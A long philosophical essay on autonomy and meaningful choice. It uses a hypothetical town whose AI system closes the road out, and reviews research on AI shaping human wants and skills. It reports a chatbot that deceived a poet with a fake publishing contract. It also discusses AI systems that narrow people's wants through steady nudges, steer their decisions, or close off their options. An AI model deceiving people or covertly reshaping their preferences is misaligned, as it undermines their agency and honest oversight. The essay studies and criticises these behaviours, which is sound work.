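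For Raz, an autonomous person must have big decisions to make, such as what work to do, as well as small ones. She must also have more than one option that lets her keep the life she has. A pianist whose fingers will be broken unless he obeys someone does not meet this condition, even if he could live well enough without playing. Finally, a person's options must be varied enough that, over a lifetime, she can use all the capacities that people have an innate drive to use, including their bodies, senses, imagination and affections.

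By this standard the town seems to have an adequate range on Tuesday. The coast, the city and the farm offer different work and company, and a person could use all those capacities in any of them. Other towns could satisfy everyone's wants and still fail the standard. If the system assigned each resident the home, job and spouse she would have liked best, and left her to choose among ten thousand films, she would be comfortable but, like the man in the pit, have only trivial choices. If it let the water in the city and on the farm become poisonous, residents would still have three places to choose from but could safely live only on the coast.

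Raz thought governments have a duty to provide an adequate range of options, but that duty might not have required the system to maintain the road. Floyd (2016), in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, writes that the duty covers minority religions, cultures and art forms as long as some group would benefit from them. Nobody has to support a practice without devotees, and "outside" had none on Monday. Floyd also argues that someone who prefers opera can reasonably decline to pay for art forms he doesn't care for, so a society of reasonable people may provide fewer options than Raz's duty demands. The residents could lose a good deal this way without anyone acting unreasonably, although declining to repair a road is different from locking a gate.

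That difference makes independence relevant. Raz held that coercion can insult a person by treating him as someone who can't run his own life, even when it takes little from him. He thought this depended partly on what a choice symbolises in a given society; the right to vote, for example, symbolises more in some countries than in others. If the residents saw being able to leave as the mark of a free citizen, closing the gate would insult all of them. In the plain case, no resident even wishes she could leave, so being able to leave probably doesn't symbolise that to them.

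Wall doubts that the cause of a closure usually matters much to autonomy. He imagines a stranger telling a driver that his car is likely to be damaged if he parks in a certain spot. The driver takes this for a threat, then learns that the danger comes from builders working overhead. His choice of parking places is no better than he thought. Wall does accept that unjustified interference can spoil the remaining options, because the person has to pursue them after being wrongly interfered with. He thinks this effect is small when a passing stranger interferes, large when a spouse or an employer does, and extremely small for most wrongful laws in a large modern state. The town's system houses, feeds and treats the residents, so in this respect it is closer to a spouse than to a distant government. If the closure was unjustified, a resident who learns of it may have reason to feel differently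 about her life on the coast.

### Bad options

Raz also held that people lose no valuable autonomy when they lose only immoral options, such as being cruel to animals, because autonomy is valuable only when used to pursue the good.

Living outside isn't immoral, so this claim doesn't excuse the closure. But if the system's designers took "bad" to mean "bad for the person", the system could remove every option it thought unwise and report that nobody had lost any valuable autonomy.

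The claim has critics even in its original meaning. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that Raz went too far in claiming both that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options don't matter to its value. Wall agrees with Raz that splitting pebbles on a beach, if it really is pointless, does nothing for a person's autonomy. But he thinks that deliberately rejecting a worthless option for a good one may make her more autonomous.

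Wall's other objection uses Bernard Williams's version of Paul Gauguin's life, in which the painter abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, but painting is a worthwhile aim that Gauguin has built his life around. Wall thinks Gauguin has an interest in being able to go, although others don't owe him the freedom to wrong his family. Suppose a father in the city wanted to leave his young children and live beyond the gate. The system might be right to stop him for their sake, but on Wall's view it would still take away something that mattered to his autonomy. That seems more accurate than saying he would lose nothing.

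### An adequate range or the best one

Wall also rejects Raz's standard of adequacy. The Old Order Amish can move about, exercise their imaginations and care for one another, so their community passes Raz's test of variety. Yet Wall thinks it plainly doesn't support autonomy. The test also concerns capacities that everyone shares, while individuals differ in what they need. A man who has built his life around a family farm may need that farm, and a dozen other occupations won't help him much if the market destroys his. Wall calls such options vital, and Raz himself recognised that people who can't carry on with their projects lose the life they have chosen.

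The most damaging objection to an adequacy standard in a case like the town's is that a range of options can be adequate without being the best a person could have. If Henry already has enough options and we could add one that would engage him, Wall thinks concern for his autonomy gives us a reason to add it. An adequacy standard gives no such reason, and it would also allow a system to close options one at a time. If three places to live were enough, residents who started with twelve could lose nine without any closure counting as a loss of autonomy.

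Wall proposes instead asking which set of options would be best for a person's autonomy, consistent with the fair claims of others. Having more options is not always better. The options must be worthwhile, and some must appeal to the person as she is or may become. "Outside" adds little for the woman on the coast at present because it doesn't appeal to her. It would matter to someone like Wall's reader of *Walden Two*, who decides to live alone in undisturbed nature for a long time. Wall notes that a standard list of basic choices, such as work, politics and intimate relationships, would probably omit that plan.

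Aiming for the best set of options requires someone to identify it. Wall says that finding the best set for a lifetime would take a "god's eye point of view", and that in practice we have to rely on rough judgements. A very capable AI system might claim to have that view. Because Wall allows that an enticing option can make a set worse, the system could then argue that closing the gate improves each resident's autonomy. A standard of adequacy is less ambitious, but residents can more easily check whether a system has met it.

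### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin held that autonomy depends on how a person relates to her own desires. In a 1971 article, Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to want it. If he gives in to the craving, he acts on a desire he would rather not have. Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or try to change them in light of higher-order values. *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a review of such theories, describes the core idea as a psychological ability to govern oneself.

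On this view, a resident who wants to live by the sea, has thought about why and is glad that she wants it can be fully autonomous on Tuesday, because the gate doesn't affect how she relates to her own motives. Even the man who asks the system every year where to live may be autonomous, if he has thought about deferring to it and approves of doing so. These theories can explain why a person with a hundred options might still feel that a compulsion controls her life, which counting her options would not explain.

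The most serious problem for these accounts is that a system able to plant a desire in someone could also make that person approve of it. Wall imagines a person who has excellent capacities for reflection but whose surroundings let someone else steer how he uses them. Such a person seems to be living on another's terms. Dworkin anticipated this problem and required that a person's reflection be independent of influences that subvert it. This requirement reintroduces something like Raz's third condition.

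Wall argues that endorsement and independence together still aren't enough for autonomy. The Man in the Pit fell in by bad luck, and nobody manipulated or coerced him, yet he can't lead his life on his own terms. A defender of endorsement can answer that he doesn't endorse his life, since he surely hates the pit. But if he came to like it without anyone influencing him, he would pass every test of endorsement and independence, and it would still be odd to call him the author of a life in which he decides only when to eat and sleep.

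The philosopher David Enoch distinguishes two values within autonomy. A person has non-alienation when her life fits her own values, and sovereignty to the extent that she controls her life, especially its major decisions. The contented man in the pit has non-alienation but not sovereignty. The woman on the coast is no more alienated on Tuesday than on Monday, but she is slightly less sovereign, because she can no longer decide whether to live in the system's care. Enoch's distinction describes her situation better than either theory does alone, though it doesn't measure how much the lost control is worth to her.

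### Four tests of a meaningful choice

An autonomous person can still make choices that mean very little. A choice is meaningful if the options differ in ways the chooser has reason to care about, the stakes are real, the judgement is her own, and the choice takes effect.

The options must differ in ways a person can learn about before she decides. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) discusses a case that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser imagined in 1977, in which a person may open one of two identical-looking doors, and one has a treasure behind it. The options differ greatly and she has every reason to care which she opens, but she can only guess because she can't tell which is which. Newcomers would be in much the same position if the system described the coast and the farm to them in the same glowing words.

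Abundance makes it harder to tell whether a choice has real stakes. If a family chooses to live on a farm and its crop fails, it still eats as well as ever, because the system feeds everyone. The choice has real stakes all the same, because the family will spend its days differently there, among different people. Stakes can be real without danger, and the Hounded Woman shows that extreme danger can ruin a choice. The family's choice would have no real stakes if the system gave it the same work, neighbours and harvest wherever it chose to live.

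Whether a judgement is someone's own is the hardest of the four to establish. The woman may ask the system which houses flood and still make up her own mind. But the data analysts followed their AI agent in 86% of decisions, even though a coin flip had determined its advice. Suppose no analyst deliberately went against the agent. Analysts who decided for themselves would still have agreed with the agent half the time by chance. Deferring in 72% of decisions and agreeing by chance in half of the other 28% would produce the 86%. On that assumption, the coin determined nearly three-quarters of the decisions, though most analysts felt that the result was mainly theirs.

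This isn't as bad as it sounds, because both options were defensible, and someone who sees little difference between two options may reasonably let a colleague sway her. But it does show that a feeling of ownership is poor evidence that a person used her own judgement. It also suggests why gentle steering deserves attention even when it leads people to good options. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch argues that even the best cases of nudging are in tension with autonomy.

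A choice can fail to take effect even when the person gets what she chose. Wall describes someone who deliberates over several options, picks the best, and then learns that it was the only one she had. She judges that her choice lacked something significant, because a different decision would have changed nothing. A resident who still believes the road is open, and decides on Tuesday to stay on the coast, is partly in this position. She could have had the city or the farm instead, so her choice of the coast over those takes effect, but her choice of it over "outside" doesn't.

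Voting is an apparent exception to this rule, since people can make a meaningful choice together even when no single ballot changes the result. If the residents vote 900 to 100 to close the road, it would be strange to say that none of the 1,000 voters made a meaningful choice. Each ballot had its effect by being counted, so a ballot that the system collected but never counted would fail the test.

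On Tuesday, a resident's choice among the coast, the city and the farm can still pass all four tests, but the system provides for people in all three places. "Outside" was the only option that let her choose whether to depend on the system. Closing the gate took that choice away from her, however many homes the system offers inside.

### Picking, choosing and opting

Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, compared standard decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Under decision theory, a person should weigh her options by her beliefs and preferences and take the best. This fits planning the week's groceries well, an example from Oxford University Press' *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (2021). It doesn't fit taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf, because the shopper has no reason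 to prefer any of them. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser called that picking, and kept the word choosing for decisions made for a reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, thinks people pick often, perhaps even in the voting booth, and that picking has the advantage of being easier.

When a person's options are equally good, a system can pick for her with almost no loss of agency. It is less clear what the system should do when her options are neither equal nor rankable. Floyd explains that for Raz, reason often rules out bad options and leaves several good ones that have no common measure. Someone torn between living on the coast and living on the farm may think neither is better. If the two were exactly tied, a slightly nicer kitchen on the farm would settle the choice, but here it wouldn't. She has to decide by her tastes and the goals she already has. This isn't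 picking, because the differences between the options matter a great deal to her.

Ullmann-Margalit reserved the word "opting" for the biggest personal decisions, such as Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved. Opting transforms a person's beliefs and desires, and is irrevocable or nearly so. The person knows that she has a real choice and that it will change her for good. Afterwards, she remains aware of the life she turned down and may measure her own life against it. Ullmann-Margalit also named two ways of entering a new life without part of this awareness.

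| | Believes she has a real choice | Knows it will transform her life |
|---|---|---|
| Opting | Yes | Yes |
| Converting | No | Yes |
| Drifting | Yes | No |

A convert feels there is no other way, while a drifter takes one small step after another and realizes only later that they added up to a marriage or a career.

Opting raises a problem that better calculation can't solve. A person can judge the options only by her current preferences, which the decision will replace. *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit's later paper on the subject, mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. His earlier self would have disapproved of the preferences his later self was glad to have, and it isn't obvious which self should decide whether he was right. In *Difficult Choices*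 (2007), Ullmann-Margalit argued that within rational choice theory a decision can be difficult only because it is hard to calculate. If that were the whole difficulty, a sufficiently powerful computer could remove it.

Ullmann-Margalit also argued that people can't justify their deepest commitments with reasons, just as mathematicians can't prove axioms within the system the axioms define. Ben-Menahem replies that people's beliefs don't form a tidy deductive system, and that people do come to doubt an ideology such as communism when they see where it has led. This is a good reply about changing one's mind after experience, but it is less help to someone who must decide beforehand.

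Ullmann-Margalit suggested breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach for a term in a foreign country before accepting a permanent post. In the town, moving from the coast to the city is an ordinary choice, but leaving the system's care for good would be a case of opting. With the road open, a resident could first spend a winter outside. A system could therefore protect people from the effects of a rash departure better by making return easy than by shutting the gate.

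### The illusion of opting

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI can make people seem to be opting when they are really converting or drifting. For example, a person who accepts a system's career ranking or recommended course of study seems to be making a decision about her life, but the system has already framed one future as realistic and desirable, and she has had little chance to question that framing. Ji thinks this can happen even when the person has plenty of options.

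Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. A chatbot praised the poems for months, then promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and sent him to a meeting that never took place. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. Ji also describes a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler programming work that graduates used to start with.

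Ji draws three demands from this. AI systems should tell people when a decision concerns a future whose value nobody can know in advance. They should fit their guidance to a person's circumstances, since a wrong choice does the most harm to people with little money and few other advisers. When guidance fails, the institutions behind it should help people return to the options they gave up, for example by keeping records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and offering second chances.

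The two cases support the argument unevenly. The guard's chatbot deceived him, and one can object to deception without any theory of big decisions. The student may have known that the job market was uncertain, as people who opt usually do. Ji also describes converts as coerced by someone, whereas Ullmann-Margalit describes them as only feeling that they have no alternative. She suspected that, long before AI, people found opting hard to face and escaped it by pretending that a big decision was small or by arranging to feel compelled. Showing that AI makes this worse would require comparing how people reach such decisions with and without it, which Ji does not do.

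Still, Ji identifies a way for the town's residents to lose a meaningful choice even while the gate stays open. Suppose the system tells a young woman that she has a 94% chance of being satisfied on the coast and a 31% chance outside. Both figures may be accurate. But if living outside would change what satisfies her, the second forecast is about the person she would become there, and she still has to decide whether to become that person. If she lets the figures settle the matter, she treats a case of opting as if she were choosing groceries.

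### Choices that a system predicts

Suppose the system knows what a resident will decide before she does. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a forum post, compares this to the puzzle about free will and the laws of physics. According to the post, the physical world determines and carries out everything a person does, but her actions are still hers because what happens depends on what she decides. Likewise, the system doesn't remove her influence over a decision just by predicting it or carrying it out for her.

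That seems right about prediction alone. If a friend correctly guesses that the woman will stay on the coast, she loses nothing. Wall thinks autonomy requires options but says it doesn't require a kind of free will that determinism would rule out.

Carrying out the choice before she makes it is different. Suppose she wakes up in a new house in the city because the system correctly predicted that she would have decided to move that week. By the post's account, the move would be hers if it followed from how she would decide. The post proposes that a system consider many hypothetical histories of a person, leave out those in which someone rewrites their mind, and work from what they decide in the rest. A process that didn't consult her decisions in this way wouldn't be following them, so even a superintelligence would still need her judgement.

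On the other hand, the fact that she would decide something does not mean she has decided it. She never weighed the move or had the chance to change her mind halfway through. By the four tests, the options differ and the stakes are real, but she has made no judgement that could take effect. A commenter on the post adds that people who leave such decisions to AI may never develop skills like controlling their short-term urges.

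Consent can close part of this gap. If she told the system last year to move her whenever it was sure she would want to go, the policy was her choice, much as a standing order at a bank is. But consent works less well for opting, because different histories would turn her into different people. Suppose she ends up wanting the coast in 60 of 100 fair histories and life outside in 40. The post's author accepts that any single history depends on its circumstances, and hopes that considering all the histories together will avoid this dependence. But she doesn't have to accept the coast just because she wants it in more of the histories. Deciding how to combine them means deciding who she should become, and if the system does that, the result is no longer simply her decision.

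The predictions also have to be accurate, and only the residents' own decisions can show whether they are. In a town of 10,000 people, a system that was right 99% of the time would move 100 of them to places they would not have chosen. Giving everyone a veto would restore some control. But the data analysts could have overruled their agent at every step and mostly didn't, so a veto may not reveal many of the mistakes. Asking the woman before moving her would take a few minutes and leave the decision with her.

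## Wants shaped by the system that satisfies them

A system that predicts what residents want can make fewer mistakes by understanding them better or by making them easier to predict. If it influenced their wants, it could grant every request while people asked for less and less. Whether they would be worse off depends partly on whether their resulting wants were still their own.

### The fox and the grapes

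In one of Aesop's fables, a starving fox can't reach the grapes on a high vine and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes*, the title chapter of his 1983 book, turns the fable into a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he doesn't want them because he can't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls this adjustment of wants to what is possible adaptive preference formation.

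Suppose some residents wanted to live outside until they heard that the gate would close, and then decided that the winters there were too cold anyway. The fact that nobody wants to leave can't justify the closure, because the closure is the reason these residents don't. Berlin had asked whether people regain their freedom by changing their wants, while Elster asks whether the new wants count in favour of whatever changed them. The woman on the coast liked the sea before anyone thought of shutting the gate, so her case differs from the fox's.

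Some people fit their wants to their circumstances on purpose. A resident who hears about the closure might admit that he would have liked to leave, decide that regret would spoil his life, and cultivate an interest in farming. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. He noticed that planners tend to place more value on what they can have, while the fox belittles what he can't have, often more than he needs to. But those are only tendencies, and both the farmer and the fox end up with wants that suit their options.

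Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three attempts in Elster's work to distinguish adaptation more sharply from deliberate planning, and rejects them all. Elster calls adaptation purely causal, but deliberate planning has causes too. He says that adaptation happens behind a person's back, but so does getting hungry, and nobody thinks that hunger threatens autonomy. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while planned ones are shaped by higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. But higher-order preferences can be adaptive themselves. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a wife brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her circumstances may have produced that wish rather than her reluctance to wash the dishes.

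Colburn's own answer is that adaptation involves covert influence, which can explain a person's want only while it stays hidden from her. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. A woman in the audience thinks she wants ice cream because it is delicious. If she learns about the advertisements, she will either find reasons of her own to want it or regard the want as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't keep thinking the grapes are sour once he knows his only reason is that he can't reach them. The resident who took up farming, however, can explain exactly what he did and carry on farming.

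### When adapting is reasonable

Donald Bruckner, who defends many adaptive preferences as rational, argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences that people form through covert influence. Whether someone has good reason to want ice cream is a separate question from how she came to want it. Most people like the food they grew up with and would have liked something else if they had grown up elsewhere, but they have no reason to give it up. For Bruckner, aVpreference's standing depends on whether the person endorses it when she reflects on it. In his reply to Colburn, he adds that she should reflect on how she formed the preference as well as on what she prefers.

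The two philosophers disagree less than this suggests, because both would want to know what happens when a person learns how she came to want something. A possible test is whether she still wants it, for reasons she accepts, after she has learned this and had time to reflect.

Martha Nussbaum's cases are harder for such a test. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, who spent her working life carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala, India. Men there did lighter work for higher pay, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Unlike the fox, she had not given up an earlier want. She might fully understand how she came to accept her position and still see no alternative. Nussbaum concluded that governments should judge how people are doing by a list of central capabilities, such as education and control over one's surroundings, instead of by how satisfied they are.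 She also considered it important that people who gain these capabilities rarely want to lose them.

A person like Jayamma needs some experience of the alternative, or at least contact with people who have lived it, before we can learn much from her reflection. The table applies both parts of the test to five residents who don't want to live outside.

| Resident | Why she or he doesn't want to live outside | What the test finds |
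|---|---|---|
| The woman on the coast | She has always loved the sea | Her preference stands |
| A man who had planned to leave | He decided the winters were too cold once he heard about the closure | He may want to leave again, or find better reasons to stay |
| The resident who took up farming | He chose to stop wanting what he was about to lose | His preference stands, because he already knows its cause |
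| A woman in the city | For years the system showed her only the worst of life outside | Her preference is in doubt until she hears the rest |
| A child born after the closure | He has never met anyone who lived there | Nobody can tell until he knows more about it |

The farmer's case shows that the test doesn't answer Elster's question. The farmer's preference is his own, but he formed it because the gate was about to close, so it can't help justify closing the gate. Similarly, a prisoner who takes up chess to make his sentence bearable may truly come to love the game, but that doesn't help justify the sentence.

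The test can also fail if the system runs it. A system that could give the woman in the city a false picture of life outside could also give her a false account of how she got that picture, or teach her not to mind. The residents would need a record of what the system had shown them, and someone independent of the system to read it. Even then, a visit outside might change what the child wants instead of revealing it.

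### A system that narrows what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, gave an early account of how AI could produce this kind of adaptation without anyone intending it. Many safety researchers aim for intent alignment, where an AI system does what people intend or would approve of. Mitelut and his co-authors represent this as choosing the action a that maximises

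E(H(a), I)

where I is what the person intends, H(a) is how she would evaluate the action, and E is the AI's expectation of how acceptable the action will be to her. Nothing in the formula holds I or H fixed. The AI can score well by solving people's problems, but it can also do so by making their goals simpler, and they think a powerful system will tend towards simplifying because it is easier.

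They doubt that people would notice. Psychologists distinguish the feeling of having caused something, called the sense of agency, from actually having caused it. People usually feel that a thought or goal is theirs simply because they have it, and they can keep feeling this way when somebody else is steering them, as most of the data analysts seem to have done. Mitelut and colleagues go further and suggest that an AI able to predict, say, more than 30% of a person's choices could be said to preempt her agency. That threshold seems far too low, since most people's friends could predict that many of their choices.

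Their remedy is to reward the system separately for preserving agency, which they define as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. If f(g) is the value of goal g, taking into account both how much it would contribute to a person's long-term well-being and whether she could achieve it, her agency at time t is the sum over all her goals:

F = Σ f(g)

Suppose the woman's ratings of 10, 8, 6 and 2 for the coast, the city, the farm and "outside" measure these values. Her agency is then 26 on Monday and 24 on Tuesday. But if the system also improved the coast from 10 to 15, the sum would rise to 29, and the closure would seem to have benefited her. To prevent this, the authors multiply the new value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor ζ. They want to allow for a penalty so severe that no economic gain could outweigh the loss, which requires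 a negative ζ.

The formula doesn't quite do what they want, because it scores removing an option higher than making it worse. Suppose ζ is −10 and the system makes leaving half as valuable, perhaps by cutting off hospital care for those who go. The new value of "outside" is 1, so it contributes −10, and the total is 10 + 8 + 6 − 10 = 14. If the system shuts the gate instead, the new value is 0, so it contributes 0, and the total is 24. Subtracting 10 points for every point of value lost solves the problem. Making leaving half as valuable then gives 25 − 10 = 15, and shutting the gate gives 24 − 20 = 4. Even with the improved coast, the closure would score only 29 − 20 = 9, well below the 26 for changing nothing.

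The full proposal adds up these agency scores for everyone an action affects, and has the AI maximise that total plus the usual score for satisfying intent. Because f measures contributions to well-being, the system couldn't raise the score just by persuading the woman to stop caring about "outside". But somebody has to decide what f is. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems must increasingly make these evaluations, because people won't be able to foresee the effects of very complex actions. Residents would then depend on the system's judgement about which of their goals were worth protecting.

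### What the simulations show

The paper illustrates the danger with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. In one, the actions succeed 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% of the time and give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100 when they succeed, so each has an average reward of 1. The person chooses at random 10,000 times while an AI learns the value of each action from the results. Averaged over ten runs, the AI ranked the four actions best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, although the person had no reason to prefer any of them. The AI's estimates vary more for actions with uncertain rewards, so the four actions don't rank first equally often.

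In another simulation, the person's own valuations drift at random, as if the surrounding society were influencing them. The four actions still have the same average reward, and the person still chooses all of them about equally often. The simulation then adds an AI that recommends the action it predicts the person will value most and slightly raises that value. Each nudge is 1/200 as strong as the random influence. Over 10,000 steps, one action displaces the other three. The total reward is also higher than without the AI, so the person has done well by the standard of want satisfaction.

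A small nudge can have such a large effect because random influences mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. If each random influence moves a value up or down by one unit, 10,000 of them will typically move it by about 100 units. A nudge of 0.005 units, repeated 10,000 times, moves it by 50. The AI's advice also reinforces itself, because when it makes an action more valuable, the AI becomes more likely to recommend that action next.

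An AI that knew only the person's initial values still narrowed her choices, though less severely. A fixed limit on how far the AI could lower the value of any action largely prevented the narrowing, a result the authors call trivial.

These simulations show that a slight, steady influence can narrow what people want, but they don't show that an AI would learn to exert one, because the researchers built in both the nudge and its direction. The paper also describes the outcome as a loss of options, though all four actions remain available throughout and only the person's interest in them disappears. In the town, the equivalent would be a system that left the gate open but kept recommending the coast until nobody thought of anything else.

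The authors concede that their proposal is only high-level. It doesn't explain how to make an AI faithfully pursue the goal of preserving agency, and calculating everyone's future agency may be intractable. They suggest starting with a list of protected rights, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They agree that the calculation would slow AI down, and that AI could only partly change basic needs such as food. They also consider whether people might reasonably give up agency for safety, as single cells did when they became parts of larger organisms. They respond by asking who would have the authority to decide this for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all control could ever be completely safe.

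### Evidence about wants

Later work has made it more plausible that AI can shape wants. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research on how preferences form and proposes that designers regulate an AI system's influence on them over time. People tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, particularly if their preferences were weak to begin with. An assistant could therefore change people's wants without persuading them. If a resident who barely prefers the coast to the farm accepts the system's suggestion of the farm, she may come to prefer the farm because she chose it.

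Sharma and colleagues looked for such effects in the 1.5 million Claude conversations, taken from a single week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked whether a partner was abusive or whether they should leave, and accepted the answers, apparently without thinking for themselves.

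The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, in some cases acting on it by ending a relationship or cancelling subscriptions. In about 1 in 5,600, a user had acted against his own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". They found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably departed from his own values.

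This null result is weak evidence about whether Claude changes what people value. The method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would probably approve of the outcome and have nothing to report, just as the fox sincerely thinks the grapes are sour. To find out, researchers would have to record what people want, randomly assign some of them to use an assistant, and later compare what the two groups want.

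Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential for disempowerment, and it did not reliably discourage such responses. This suggests that training on approval wouldn't reliably stop an AI from changing people's wants, though it falls well short of showing that training teaches an AI to do so, as Mitelut and colleagues fear.

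In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different people may have started giving feedback.

### Choice engines

A system can make it harder for people to leave even if it neither blocks their exit nor changes what they want. They can lose the skills they need to live outside it and the judgement they need to decide whether to go.

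In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only by choosing. These powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". His argument applies particularly to what Cass Sunstein calls choice engines, AI systems that help people choose while leaving them free to decide otherwise. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), Sunstein argued that choice engines could save people money and time and improve their health and safety by correcting for missing information and biases, though self-interested designers might exploit these weaknesses. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he adds that choice engines can provide these benefits while respecting autonomy and dignity.

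Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, describes a hypothetical engine that detects that a man eats sensibly all day but loses control at ten at night, and rearranges his choices only when he needs it. He can still order anything on the menu. But if the engine also guides him on cars, insurance, medical treatment and jobs, he gets less practice at weighing options. The worse his judgement becomes, the more sense it makes to defer to the engine, so he defers more and gets even less practice. By Sunstein's two standards, welfare and freedom of choice, nothing would be wrong at any stage.

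Another question in the essay is who decides what the man would choose if he were well informed and free of bias. If the engine treats his love of late suppers as a bias, though he might see it as a preference like any other, it will steer him away from them and count this as a success. A system in the town could similarly treat any wish to live outside as a lapse of judgement, and would then have no reason to stop correcting people until the wish was gone.

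Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also worries about AI-driven nudging, which he thinks could become a kind of "autocomplete for life". But he points out that it is hard to find ways of framing a choice that reliably change people's decisions. People's tendency to overvalue what they own, for example, weakens as they gain experience of trading. Some researchers have argued that no evidence that nudging works remains after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. If so, a choice engine may have less power over people than either Sunstein or his critics suppose, although an AI that adapts to each person could be more effective than a standard form or label. Koralus also thinks that refusing AI's help would leave people overwhelmed by complicated decisions. He would rather build systems that ask people good questions and help them inquire for themselves.

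People can also exercise judgement in new ways when a machine takes over an old task. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* gives the example of autopilot, which makes corrections pilots used to make, while pilots supervise it and still know how to fly. Mill's comparison with muscles allows for this, since someone who stops carrying water can stay strong by swimming. The man who lets an engine choose his insurance may use the time to think harder about his marriage. The argument against choice engines is therefore strongest when they cover nearly every important decision, as the town's system could.

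### Evidence about skills

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a measure of whether help from AI makes people worse at deciding on their own. In words,

λ = quality of unaided decisions after repeated help − quality of unaided decisions without ever having had help

A negative λ means people have lost skill or failed to gain it, and a positive λ means the help taught them something. To estimate λ, researchers have to take the AI away and compare the people who used it with similar people who never did.

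A 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues involved about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice and showed no statistically detectable deficit on the exam. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the harm depends on how the tutor gives help.

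In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied 52 software engineers working with unfamiliar tools. According to *Brainrot* (2026), those with an AI assistant understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used it passively. They also weren't significantly faster. The sample is small, but the result resembles the one from the mathematics students.

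In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) finds that people asked a simulated AI for help more often when asking cost less, and that those who asked did worse once the AI was removed. Their later performance was more closely related to how much they kept reasoning independently than to how often they asked. But weaker puzzlers may have asked for more help, so these results don't show that asking caused the lower scores.

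AI can also improve skills. In a 2026 trial with 968 people, participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. Their performance improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect, on most of the dimensions the researchers measured. Unlike the students with the basic tutor, these participants could not get the AI to do the work for them.

These studies concern people who were still learning. The best-known evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on hospitals that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

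*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives reasons for caution about the study, which was observational and covered only 19 doctors. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. Comparing the two periods also doesn't show how well the same doctors would have done in the later one if they had never used AI.

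So there is better evidence that AI can keep people from learning than that it takes away what they have already learned. In the town, the children are therefore more of a concern than their parents. Adults who could grow food and set bones before the system arrived may keep some of that ability for years, but the children will acquire it only if somebody has them practise. The experiments are too short to show what happens over a generation, though the results with hints and guided practice suggest the loss isn't inevitable.

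People may also fail to notice what they are losing. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they had expected to be 24% faster. Current tools are much better, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own performance is relevant to residents who feel sure they could manage outside.

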